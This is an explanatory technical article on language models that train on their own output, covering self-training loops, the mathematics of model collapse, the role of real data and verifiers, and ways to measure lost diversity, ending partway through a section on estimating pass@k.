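# Safeguards for language models that train on their own output: diversity, held-out tests and drift monitoring

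## The generate, filter and train loop

A language model acquires most of its abilities from text that people wrote. In self-training, it also learns from its own output. The model generates answers or problems, a filter keeps those that look good, and developers train the model on what the filter kept. They then repeat the procedure with the new model. Developers use this method because expert solutions to hard problems are scarce and expensive, while a model can write thousands of attempts cheaply. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a loop that runs without continuous human annotation and in which each round builds on the one before. The definition allows outside components, such as checking programs and teacher models, and these account for most of the differences between loops.

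It is hard to establish how far AI companies rely on these loops. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that several leading laboratories report that AI produces most of their new code, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors. They add that nobody systematically reports how much model improvement comes from AI's ideas. Yang and colleagues present the fully autonomous loop as a vision. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) note that human approval may remain part of the process even when a system revises its own improvement procedure.

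### One round, step by step

The model at the start of round t is p_t, and p_t(y | x) is the probability that it answers question x with the text y. Each round runs as follows.

1. **Generate.** For each question x in a training set, the model writes N answers by random sampling from p_t(y | x).
2. **Filter.** An evaluator, meaning whatever scores the answers, gives each one a score r(x, y). In the simplest case the score is 1 for accept and 0 for reject.
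3. **Train.** Developers adjust the model's weights so that the accepted answers become more probable. The result is p_(t+1).
4. **Test.** They measure p_(t+1) on questions from outside the loop and begin the next round.

In an invented example, a model writes 32 solutions to the problem "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" Since 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, the answer is 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. Eight solutions end in 24, thirteen end in 23 because they leave out 360 itself, and eleven end in other numbers. A program compares each final number with 24 and keeps the eight that match. Six of these work from the exponents and two list the divisors in pairs. One of the six contains two mistakes that cancel, but the program keeps it because it checks only the final number. The eight solutions join those from thousands of other problems in the training data, and the model trained on that data, p_(t+1), should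 reach 24 more than a quarter of the time.

The target of this training has an exact form, which Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, derived for scores that are never negative:

p_(t+1)(y | x) = r(x, y) · p_t(y | x) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the average score of the old model's answers, about 8/32 in the example. A model that fitted this target perfectly would never write the rejected answers and would write each accepted one four times as often as the old model did. This factor is the same for the sound solutions and the one with the cancelling mistakes. A solution that p_t never writes stays at zero. The formula preserves the six-to-two ratio between the methods on average, but a finite sample may not. If the two listed solutions do not appear in some round, the training data contains no example of that method for this problem. Real training fits the target only roughly,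 and training on one problem also affects the model's answers to others, so the formula gives the direction of the change but not its exact result.

### Who evaluates, and what enters from outside

A **verifier** checks answers by a fixed procedure. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) built an early loop of this type around GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model. They supplied about ten worked examples and a large set of questions with answers but no worked solutions. The model wrote out its reasoning for each question, and the loop kept the reasoning that reached the known answer. Questions that the model never solves yield no training data, so the loop eventually stalls. They therefore gave the model the correct answer to each failed question as a hint, had it write reasoning towards that answer, and trained it on the reasoning with the hint removed.

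On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for a GPT-J trained directly on the answers. The check was the weak point, because a guess on a five-option question passes one time in five, whatever the reasoning. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more randomly to get more data, they collected more right answers with bad reasoning, and the resulting models were worse.

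Singh and colleagues applied the same idea, under the name ReST-EM, to Google's much larger PaLM 2 models. They used 7,500 competition maths problems from the MATH dataset, with solutions checked against reference answers, and 2,342 introductory programming problems from the APPS dataset, with solutions checked by unit tests. The model wrote 32 solutions per maths problem and 64 per programming problem, and the loop kept at most ten for each so that easy problems would not dominate the training data. Accuracy on the maths test reached 41% in the second round and 41.9% in the third. The programming score fell in the second round, which they attributed to overfitting on a small set of problems. Both of these loops retrain the original model each round instead of continuing from the latest one. In the ReST-EM experiments, this made little difference on APPS but gave substantially better results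 on a separate programming test. People supply a verifier loop with the questions and an answer or set of tests for each.

**The model as its own judge.** Requests for advice or a letter have no answer key, so in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model grade its own answers. They first trained Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written answers to instructions and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. In each later round, a separate, fixed model wrote new instructions. The model in training wrote four answers to each and graded them out of five, and the best and worst answers formed a pair. The researchers then trained the next model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred text more probable relative to the other.

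Two such rounds raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, from 9.9% to 20.4%. The average answer also more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues warn that this may explain part of the gain. Mathematics and logical reasoning improved little. Human judgement enters this loop mainly through the seed data, although Claude 2, another company's model, helped to choose when to stop training within a round.

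*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version of the loop in which the score is just log p_t(y | x), the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives to its answer. This score adds no new information about the question, so if the correct answer is 24 but the model gives a higher probability to a solution ending in 23, the wrong solution scores higher.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on questions alone, using a majority vote in place of known answers. The model samples 64 answers to each question, and the most frequent one becomes the pseudo-label, an answer that training treats as correct although no trusted source has confirmed it. Each sampled answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, then uses 32 of the samples. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9%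 to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after training on the same questions without their answers.

In the divisor problem the vote picks 23, so thirteen wrong solutions earn the reward and all eight correct ones earn nothing. Surprisingly, the method works on AIME, even though the vote was right for only 37% of questions at the start. Zuo and colleagues explain that 92% of the individual rewards were still right because the model's mistakes were scattered, and a wrong answer that differs from a wrong pseudo-label correctly earns zero. When the model repeats one mistake, as with 23, far fewer rewards are right. In the divisor problem, only the eleven assorted answers out of 32 receive the right reward. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error. One is chance in a finite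 sample, which more samples reduce. The other is a bias in the model's majority answer, which the loop generally cannot identify without outside supervision.

In self-play, the model generates the problems as well as the solutions. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model as both proposer and solver. In one of its three task types, the proposer writes a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program and records the output. The solver must then predict that output by reasoning alone, and Python checks the prediction. If the solver succeeds in a share s of its attempts, the proposer's reward is 1 − s, except that it is zero when s is 0 or 1. A task solved in two of eight attempts gives a reward of 0.75, and one solved in seven of eight gives 0.125. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest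 rewards to tasks that the solver rarely solves.

The loop uses no human-written problems, but the interpreter supplies a correct output for every program that runs. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains question-answering models in a similar way and relies on a search environment for outside information. A self-play loop without such an environment has to rely on a judge or a vote, so the model supplies both the problems and the answers.

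### The basic measurements

pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer solves a problem, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples does, both averaged over a test set. For a problem that the model solves with probability q, pass@k is 1 − (1 − q)^k. Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. On a test of ten problems, a model that solves each one half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@8 of 99.6%. If, after training, it always solves six of them and never solves the other four, pass@1 rises to 60% and pass@8 falls to 60%.

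**Policy entropy** is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities across the positions in a text. The entropy at each position is −Σ p_i log p_i, where p_i is the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of log 4, about 1.39. If one token has a probability of 97% and three have 1% each, the entropy is about 0.17, and repeated samples will look much alike.

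**KL divergence** measures how far the current model p has moved from a reference model q, usually the starting model. It is defined as KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)], summed over possible outputs, and is zero when the two models agree everywhere. In the divisor example, the evaluator accepted a quarter of the answers, so a new model that fit the accepted answers perfectly would have a KL divergence of log 4 from the old one on that question. A stricter filter therefore moves the model further in a single round.

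**Held-out and out-of-distribution data.** A held-out set is a set of test items that the loop never uses for training or for selecting data. The AIME result above was not held out, because the model trained on the test questions, but Zuo and colleagues also found gains on benchmarks they had not trained on. An out-of-distribution test is stricter and uses kinds of problems that the training data does not contain. Zhao and colleagues trained only on code tasks and then tested on mathematics, where their two 7-billion-parameter models gained 10.9 and 15.2 points on average.

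### Four ways the loop fails

The examples show most of what can go wrong. A method can drop out of the training data by chance, and over many rounds such losses can lead to model collapse, in which the model's output loses rare content and later quality. A vote for 23 makes 23 more common in the next round. A judge may give longer answers higher scores even when they are no better. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) attributes this last problem in self-rewarding loops to a judge that stops improving while the model continues to train against it. Pu and colleagues cite evidence that the scores a system uses to accept updates can rise while correctness by an outside measure falls. Abilities that the loop does not exercise can also decline. On ARC-Challenge, a test of science questions, Yuan and colleagues' model fell from 57.5% to 53.1% over the two self-rewarding rounds.

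| Failure | How it arises | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Lost variety | Rare solutions miss the sample, drop out of the training data and become rarer still | Measure variety every round and enforce it in the training data |
| Reinforced evaluator errors | The evaluator accepts a wrong answer, and training makes that answer more common | Re-score an anchor set, a fixed set of items with trusted human labels, to check the evaluator |
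| Over-optimisation of the score | Outputs acquire features that raise the score but not the quality | Test on held-out items with a different evaluator, and stop when the score and the test diverge |
| Loss of untrained abilities | Training changes weights on which other skills also depend | Run held-out and out-of-distribution tests, with a gate: a rule that blocks a new version if it does worse |

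Comparing each new version only with the previous one can miss a slow decline. If a gate allows a loss of half a point per round as noise, the model can lose five points over ten rounds without failing a single test. Developers therefore also need to compare each new version with the model they started from.

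## How repeated self-training narrows a model

A self-training loop can lose variety in two ways. Each round trains on a finite sample, so rare outputs drop out by chance. The filter may also accept some kinds of output more often than others, and repeated rounds multiply that difference.

### Loss through finite sampling

The simplest generative model is a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with a mean μ and a variance σ². In each round it produces n numbers. The next model is the Gaussian that fits them by maximum likelihood, which means that it makes those n numbers as probable as possible. Its mean is the average of the sample, and its variance is the average squared distance from that average. A sample lies closer to its own average than to μ, so the fitted variance comes out slightly too small:

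E[σ²_(t+1)] = (1 − 1/n) · σ²_t

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, derive the same factor for the first fit in their analysis of repeated Gaussian estimation. After t rounds, the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)^t of the original. With n = 100, it falls by 1% per round, to about 37% of the original after 100 rounds. The mean also drifts because nothing pulls it back towards μ. After 100 rounds, its expected squared error is about 63% of the original variance, equal to the expected loss in the model's variance.

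Most runs lose more variance than the average, because a few runs in which the variance happens to grow raise the mean. After 100 rounds, the median variance is only about 13% of the original. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n would correct the bias and keep the expected variance constant, but the median would still fall to about 36%, because random percentage gains and losses do not cancel. For example, a 10% loss followed by a 10% gain leaves 99% of the original. In *ForTIFAI* (2025), a simulated Gaussian eventually collapsed even with the standard estimators, and much sooner when the researchers added noise to them.

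The loss is more abrupt in text, which consists of discrete items. Suppose a fact or a solution method has a probability of 0.001. The chance that it is missing from 1,000 samples is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. If the next model copies the frequencies in its sample, the missing item gets a probability of zero and no later round can bring it back. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) analyses this case for a model with a separate parameter for every possible output. The number of different outputs the model can produce never rises, and eventually only one remains. Each output's chance of being the last one equals its share of the first sample, so the last one is usually a common output.

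A measure of overall diversity barely changes during the early losses. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (Zenil, 2026) uses 1 − Σ q_i², the chance that two random outputs differ, where q_i is the probability of output i. Resampling N items multiplies its expected value by (1 − 1/N) each round, the same law as for the Gaussian. With N = 1,000, one round lowers it by 0.1% on average but has a better than one in three chance of deleting our item, whose probability is 0.001.

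These results are exact for a table of frequencies. A neural network shares its parameters among related texts, so an item missing from one round's data usually keeps a small probability and may return. The network also makes fitting errors, which the calculation leaves out.

### Loss through filtering

Let a(y) be the acceptance rate of output y, the chance that the evaluator accepts it. With a(y) in place of the score, the training target given earlier becomes

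p_(t+1)(y) = a(y) · p_t(y) / Z_t

where Z_t is the overall acceptance rate. If the acceptance rates stay the same, then p_t(y) is proportional to p_0(y) · a(y)^t, and the ratio between two methods A and B changes by a factor of [a(A)/a(B)]^t after t rounds.

Suppose methods A and B are both correct and start equally common, but the evaluator accepts 84% of solutions that use A and 80% of those that use B. A then passes 5% more often. Since 1.05^20 is about 2.65, the ratio of A to B is about 73 to 27 after 20 rounds. It reaches 92 to 8 after 50 rounds and 99 to 1 after 100. Larger samples do not prevent B's decline, because it is not due to chance. Such small preferences are easy to introduce. A time limit on unit tests can reject a slow but correct program, and a judge may prefer one layout to another. A method that is easy to get wrong also becomes less common while the model keeps making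 mistakes with it.

An unbiased correctness filter accepts every correct solution at the same rate, so the factor is 1 and the ratio stays the same in expectation. This expectation is an average over possible runs of the loop. In the divisor problem, the verifier kept six solutions that work from the exponents and two that list the divisors. If the next round again keeps eight correct solutions, there is a 10% chance (0.75^8) that none of them lists the divisors. With enough rounds, every run ends with a single method, which is exponents in 75% of runs and listing in 25%. The exponent method's average share is still 75%, although each run has lost one of its two methods.

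The speed at which methods are lost depends on the number of accepted solutions. With eight per round, the expected chance that two of them use different methods falls by an eighth each round, to about a quarter of its starting value after ten rounds. Strict filters and hard problems speed up the loss because they leave fewer accepted solutions. In practice the loss will be slower, because other problems in the training data call for the same methods and help the model retain them.

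Sampling at a temperature T below 1 makes likely outputs even likelier, because the sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. At T = 0.9, a 60 to 40 split between two outputs becomes 76 to 24 after ten rounds of self-training and 97 to 3 after twenty. The change accelerates because each round starts from a larger imbalance.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

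Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made model collapse widely known with a 2023 preprint, *The Curse of Recursion*, and a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They trained successive Gaussian mixtures, image models and language models on the output of their predecessors, and rare content in the original distribution disappeared first. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues point out in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that those experiments drew a fixed number of samples from the previous model each time, so all older data, including the real data, dropped out of training.

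Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing the old training data in each round with adding the new data to it. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In each round they sampled a synthetic dataset the same size as the original and trained a new model from scratch. When the synthetic data replaced the old data, the error on test stories rose every round, and it rose faster at a sampling temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. When the data accumulated, the error stayed level or fell. To test whether the larger dataset explained part of this advantage, they also trained models on the same growing amounts of purely synthetic data. Those models still got worse, but more slowly than when new data replaced the old.

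Their mathematical result concerns linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. Each round takes the same T inputs, labels them with the previous model's predictions plus random noise of variance σ², and fits a new model. If only the latest batch is used for the fit, the expected error of the nth model is

n · σ²d / (T − d − 1)

as Dohmatob and colleagues had shown earlier. If the batches accumulate, the factor n becomes 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The reason is that the ith batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives. Its noise moves the model by a proportional amount, and the squared error by 1/i².

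| Data used for the nth fit | Error at n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest batch only | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Synthetic data only, but n times as much | 1 | about 2.9 | about 5.2 |
| All batches, including the real one | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 |

The values are multiples of the first model's error. The proof assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, at least d + 2 data points per batch, and a true relationship between inputs and outputs that is linear. Even under these assumptions, accumulation limits the damage but never brings the error below the first model's.

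Turgeman and Tirer found a similar limit for the Gaussian. If a loop starts with 100 real data points and pools everything it generates afterwards, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the true value, even if all later data is synthetic. In the earlier example, where each round's data replaced the last, the variance fell to 37% of the true value after 100 rounds.

The experiments support accumulation less clearly than the theorems do. Even the "real" data in the language experiment was synthetic, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories collection, which uses a kindergarten-level vocabulary. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tested variational autoencoders, a type of image generator, on photographs of faces. The error continued to rise under accumulation, though much more slowly than under replacement. The generated faces still varied by gender but no longer had glasses or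 accessories. They also cite an experiment by Martínez and colleagues, with a different architecture and a much smaller dataset, in which quality declined quickly even though the data accumulated.

Whether the faces count as collapse depends on the definition. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term for error that grows substantially from round to round, and in their theory for error that grows without limit. Other researchers use it for the loss of all but a few kinds of output, for drift towards uniform randomness, or for the amplification of artefacts from earlier models. Under a definition based on the loss of rare content, a generator that no longer produces faces with glasses has begun to collapse, regardless of its average error.

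Zelikman and Singh's loops fall between the two cases, because each round starts from the original model, whose weights still reflect its training on human text. A method that drops out of one round's data may therefore keep its original probability.

### How much real data is enough

A loop can also take in fresh real data each round, and several papers from 2025 and 2026 calculate how little is enough. Their answers range from a single data point to more human data than synthetic data. They differ largely because the papers study different kinds of model and set different standards of success.

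The single data point comes from Jangjoo and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Physical Review Letters*. They studied exponential families, in which the log-probability of an output is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a normalising constant. The Gaussian and Poisson distributions belong to this class, and so does the Ising model, a standard physical model of magnetism. In each round they drew M samples from the current model and m from the real distribution q, and refitted the parameters θ. With m = 0, maximum likelihood leads to collapse. With m of 1 or more, the parameters can settle into a stable distribution proportional to

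exp(−2m · KL(q ‖ p_θ))

where p_θ is the model with parameters θ. M does not appear in this formula, so one real point can prevent collapse however many synthetic ones surround it. Gulf News' *As AI learns from AI, experts warn of model collapse* reported the result as a hopeful sign and noted that the researchers had tested simple statistical models and no chatbots. The real point has to be a new one every round. A single example added once would not have this effect.

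Preventing collapse in this sense is a low standard, because a model can meet it and still be inaccurate or repetitive. For a Gaussian with fixed variance, the formula implies that the mean keeps an expected squared error of σ²/(2m). With one real point per round, the model is therefore never more accurate than the average of two real observations, even after thousands of rounds. The result is worse for a frequency table with a very large number of rare outcomes, which is closer to text. For such a table, the formula implies that two random outputs are identical with probability 1/(2m + 1), which is one in three when m = 1. Reducing this to one in a thousand takes about 500 real items per round.

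Regularisation, which holds parameters near preset values, can also stop collapse without any real data. It worked for Jangjoo and colleagues' Ising model but failed for their Poisson model. They caution that the results may not carry over to large neural networks, which have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes.

According to Zenil, the error disappears altogether in a model with finitely many outcomes if two conditions hold. The shares α_t of outside data in each round t must add up to infinity, and N_t · α_t, the number of real examples per round, must grow without limit, where N_t is the sample size. The share can still shrink towards zero. In a version of the model without sampling noise, a share of 1/(t + 2) eventually removes the whole initial error, while a share of 1/(t + 2)² permanently leaves half of it. A constant number of real examples per round does not meet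 the second condition, which agrees with the error that remains in the single-point case.

Both of these analyses discard old data. Turgeman and Tirer let it accumulate, and they assume that developers cannot tell real from synthetic text, as is often true of web data. For a Gaussian, the estimates converge to the truth if and only if the share of real data in each new batch, multiplied by the batch's weight in the whole pool, adds up to infinity over the rounds. Any fixed share above zero is enough, as is one that shrinks like 1/log t, but one that shrinks like 1/√t is too small.

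Convergence can still be extremely slow. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the mean converges at the best possible rate if less than half of each batch is synthetic, and that above half, convergence slows as the synthetic share rises. With batches of equal size and a synthetic share α above one half, the squared error falls roughly as t^(−2(1−α)). Halving the error takes about 32 times as many rounds when 90% of the data is synthetic, but only twice as many when less than half is. Their experiments with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, showed a similar pattern on a set of small photographs.

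Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, set a much stricter requirement for human data. They model a generator that chooses among n categories, samples at a given temperature and makes some training error. Their theorem guarantees that the model stays close to a stable distribution if the ratio of human to synthetic data exceeds a threshold, which rises steeply as the rarest category gets rarer. For large n, they suggest a ratio that grows faster than n^2.5 for the error to shrink in proportion to 1/n.

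The paper presents this ratio as a minimum, but the theorem only shows that it is sufficient, and it can be far higher than necessary. If T = 1, training is exact and the rarest category has a probability of 0.001, the theorem requires more than two million human examples per synthetic one. In the same equations, however, the model converges to the human distribution for any ratio above zero. The paper's point about measurement is more useful. In ordinary (Euclidean) distance, two distributions over many categories can look almost identical even when they have no category in common, so earlier guarantees in that distance gave little assurance about rare content.

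None of these theorems gives a figure for a language model. They also tend to leave out errors unrelated to sample size. In *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), a single approximation error, truncation, is enough to make the model drift from the real distribution, even when the loop receives a fixed share of fresh data every round. A developer also runs a limited number of rounds, so cannot rely on a result that holds only in the infinite limit. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) uses measurements from one round to forecast how likely a model is to lose most of a rare region within a set number of further rounds.

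It also matters whether the real data is new. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers put a small part of the original dataset back into training each round, which slowed the decline but did not prevent eventual collapse.

### Verification as an alternative to real data

Most self-training loops filter their data, which the theorems above do not cover. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues that selecting good synthetic data can prevent collapse and examines when this works. By the filtering formula, accuracy rises if the evaluator accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, stays the same if it accepts both equally often, and falls if it accepts wrong ones more often. For example, if the evaluator accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the model fits the filtered data perfectly, the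 odds of a correct answer triple every round. A model that starts at 25% accuracy then reaches 50%, 75% and 90% over three rounds.

An imperfect evaluator can be good enough for rapid progress at first, but over many rounds the formula concentrates the model on whatever the evaluator accepts most often. A wrong solution that passes every time, such as the one with two cancelling mistakes, is kept along with the correct ones.

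Zenil generalizes this to self-improvement. If a model Q produces an unlimited amount of text and a successor R learns to predict it, R's expected loss is the entropy of Q plus KL(Q ‖ R). This loss is smallest when R equals Q, so perfect self-imitation changes nothing, and imitation from a finite sample adds only random change. Any consistent improvement has to come from something else in the loop, such as a filter.

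An earlier version of Zenil's paper claimed that collapse must follow once the share of outside data tends to zero. The current version drops that claim, because the share can fall to zero slowly without harm. It also counts more things as outside input. A chess program can learn entirely from games against itself because the rules determine who wins, and a proof checker can reject an invalid proof without relying on the model that wrote it. In both cases, the share of human-written data can fall to zero while an independent standard of success remains.

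This broader claim is more plausible but harder to test. If every successful loop turns out to contain some outside constraint, the theory can explain any result. A useful test needs loops with a known amount of outside information, ideally including one with none.

### Self-training without a verifier: the OLMo-2 experiment

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues investigated why some papers on self-training report improvement and others report collapse (*Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Findings of EACL, 2026). Work on collapse had mostly used very small models and unfiltered text, while reports of improvement came from capable models with carefully designed prompts and filters. They therefore combined a capable model with a simple loop that had almost no safeguards. They chose OLMo-2, a family of open language models, because its original training data is public.

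The experiment used the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2. In each round, the model generated one billion tokens of text and then trained on them, with the same settings as OLMo-2's second stage of training. The model generated each text either without a prompt or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a document in the original corpus. After each of three rounds, the researchers measured the average score on six benchmarks and the perplexity on the original corpus. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

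| Model and prompt length | Benchmark average, start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Perplexity, start to round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no prompt | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 | 11.0 to 11.8 |
| 7B, 3 tokens | 59.9 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 58.4 | 11.0 to 12.0 |
| 7B, 64 tokens | 59.9 | 59.8 | 59.5 | 59.0 | 11.0 to 12.0 |
| 13B, no prompt | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 | 9.6 to 10.2 |
| 13B, 3 tokens | 65.3 | 64.6 | 64.0 | 63.1 | 9.6 to 10.1 |
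| 13B, 64 tokens | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 63.6 | 9.6 to 10.1 |

The declines are small, between 0.9 and 2.2 points, and the results do not include the variation between repeated runs. But the average fell in every round of all six settings, which is unlikely to have happened by chance. Nakamura and colleagues call this "collapse", a strong word for a loss of this size over three rounds. Perplexity changed less consistently, and it improved in the first round for the 13B model without a prompt.

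They also tested filters on the 7B model for one round without prompts. The model generated three billion tokens, and they kept the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity according to the model itself. The benchmark averages were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5 respectively, compared with 59.5 without a filter and 59.9 for the original model. As expected, even the best filter only matched the original model, because a score based on the model's own probabilities adds no outside information, as in the self-rewarding loop described earlier.

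To rule out a fault in the training settings, Nakamura and colleagues trained the same models on a billion tokens of real text. The 7B model improved to 60.6 with one corpus and 66.3 with another. The larger gain is reported for the corpus the model had already seen, which is surprising enough to suggest that the two labels are swapped. The 13B model stayed at 65.3 with one corpus and slipped to 65.1 with the other, both above the 64.5 it scored after training on its own text. For the 13B model, then, much of the contrast between self-generated and real text is between a slight loss and no change.

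Finite sampling is unlikely to explain the decline, since three rounds of a billion tokens each should lose little apart from very rare items. The researchers' analysis also suggests another cause. They found no consistent link between benchmark scores and diversity, measured as the average similarity between texts, although such an average could miss the loss of rare content. Quality showed a clearer trend. When GPT-4o compared samples in pairs, it chose the original corpus over the 7B model's unprompted text in 86% of cases in the first round and 98% in the third. Each model's errors entered the training data, and the next model learned from them.

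### Whether successful loops depend on outside information

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that reported successes come from human-designed pipelines that "inject external intelligence" and that these successes owe little to the model's autonomous refinement. Their experiment, in which training on unverified text made two capable models slightly worse, supports only part of this conclusion. They did not run a loop with a correctness check, so they inferred their claim about successful loops from other people's work.

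The verifier loops of Zelikman, Singh and Zhao mostly fit the claim about "external intelligence", since each relied on an answer key, unit tests or a Python interpreter. The claim holds for all three if the term includes any procedure whose results the model cannot influence. If it means human data, Zhao and colleagues' self-play loop is a counterexample, because it used no human-written problems.

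Majority voting is harder to explain this way, because Zuo and colleagues' model roughly tripled its competition score without a verifier or an answer key. People chose the questions and a program compared the final answers, but neither indicated which answer was right.

This is probably because the model could already produce the correct answers given many attempts, and training on the vote taught it to produce them in one. Zenil draws a related distinction between acquiring new information and getting better access to information that a system already has. Voting gives better access, so it can improve a model without outside evidence, but it cannot correct a repeated mistake such as the answer 23 in the divisor problem.

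Nakamura and colleagues' claim is therefore too strong when applied to all improvement. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that a loop needs a selection rule that favours correct outputs, and that without outside information this rule can only draw on cases where the model already gives the correct answer more often than any one wrong answer.

Voting also reduces variety, as a low sampling temperature does, because it rewards the most common answer and makes the others rarer. A sound verifier does not penalise uncommon correct answers, but the verified training data is still a finite sample. Accuracy in a verified loop can rise every round while the model uses fewer and fewer methods to reach correct answers.

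## Measuring the loss of diversity

A model's accuracy can rise while it loses ways of solving problems, so developers measure variety separately. They can compare the wording of the outputs, their meaning, the model's token probabilities or the range of problems it solves. These measures often give conflicting results, so a training loop can appear to maintain variety on one measure while losing it on another.

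### Wording and meaning

The simplest measure, distinct-n, uses n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. For a set of outputs,

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

A value of 1 means that no sequence occurs twice. Common word pairs recur in any long text, so the value falls as outputs get longer, even if they are no more alike. Text made of random words gets a very high value.

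Self-BLEU measures how much the outputs overlap. It is based on BLEU, a score from machine translation that compares a text with a set of reference texts:

BLEU = b · (P_1 · P_2 · P_3 · P_4)^(1/4)

Here P_n is roughly the share of the text's n-grams that also occur in a reference, and b is a penalty for texts shorter than the references. Self-BLEU scores each output against all the others and averages the scores, so a higher value means less variety. It tends to rise with the number of outputs, because each extra output is another chance for a match.

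The compression ratio is the size of a file containing all the outputs divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip. Repetitive text compresses well, so it has a high ratio. The measure detects long templates, but gzip only matches text within the previous 32 kilobytes, so it misses repetition between outputs that are further apart.

None of these three measures recognises a paraphrase. Measures of meaning start from embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. For outputs with embeddings e_1 to e_N, the mean embedding distance is

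D = average of 1 − cos(e_i, e_j) over all pairs i < j

The Vendi score uses the same similarities differently. They form an N × N matrix K with ones on the diagonal, and if λ_1 to λ_N are the eigenvalues of K/N, then

Vendi = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i)

The result is an effective number of different outputs. It equals 1 if all N outputs are identical and N if no two have anything in common. Suppose a large sample contains ten equally common kinds of output with nothing in common, and five disappear. The Vendi score falls from 10 to 5, but the mean distance only falls from about 0.9 to 0.8. Losing rare content barely changes even the Vendi score, since deleting a kind that makes up 0.1% of the sample changes it by less than 1%. Both measures also depend on the embedding model, which may place two different solutions close together because they concern the same problem.

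The divisor problem from earlier shows how far two measures can disagree. Three answers describe one method in different words:

- Add one to each exponent, then multiply.
- Increase every power by 1 and take the product.
- The exponents plus one, multiplied together, give the count.

Three others describe different methods in nearly the same words:

- We count the divisors by using the exponents.
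- We count the divisors by listing the pairs.
- We count the divisors by testing the numbers.

For the Vendi score, let the similarity be 1 if two answers use the same method and 0 otherwise.

| Set of answers | distinct-2 | Vendi score by method |
|---|---|---|
| One method, varied wording | 22/22 = 1.00 | 1 |
| Three methods, one template | 13/21 = 0.62 | 3 |

If a loop moved from the second set to the first, its distinct-2 would rise by more than half even though it had lost two of its three methods. R-Diverse, a self-play approach covered in the next section, avoids this by comparing problems according to the skills they require.

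### Distinct solutions and rare cases

The most direct measure is the number of distinct correct solutions. A verifier removes the wrong answers, a person or a judge sorts the rest by method, and the score is the number of methods found. If q_m is the chance that one sample is a correct solution by method m, the expected number of methods in N samples is

Σ_m [1 − (1 − q_m)^N]

In the divisor example, two of the 32 samples listed the divisors in pairs, a rate of 6.25%. At that rate, eight samples have a 40% chance of including this method at least once, and 32 samples have an 87% chance. Counts of methods are therefore not comparable between different sample sizes. Sorting the samples by method also takes a lot of work, and the result depends on what counts as a separate method.

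Developers can measure coverage of rare cases by listing them in advance and recording what share appears at least once in a set of outputs. A case with probability p has a 95% chance of appearing in about 3/p outputs, or 3,000 outputs if p is 0.001. Developers can use fewer outputs by writing prompts that call for each rare case and testing whether the model can still handle it. Neither method detects the loss of cases that nobody thought to list.

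### Estimating pass@k

pass@k measures variety by its practical effect, but drawing exactly k answers per problem gives a noisy estimate. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use a standard estimator from work on code generation. For each problem, the model writes n answers, with n at least k, and c of them are correct. Then

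pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

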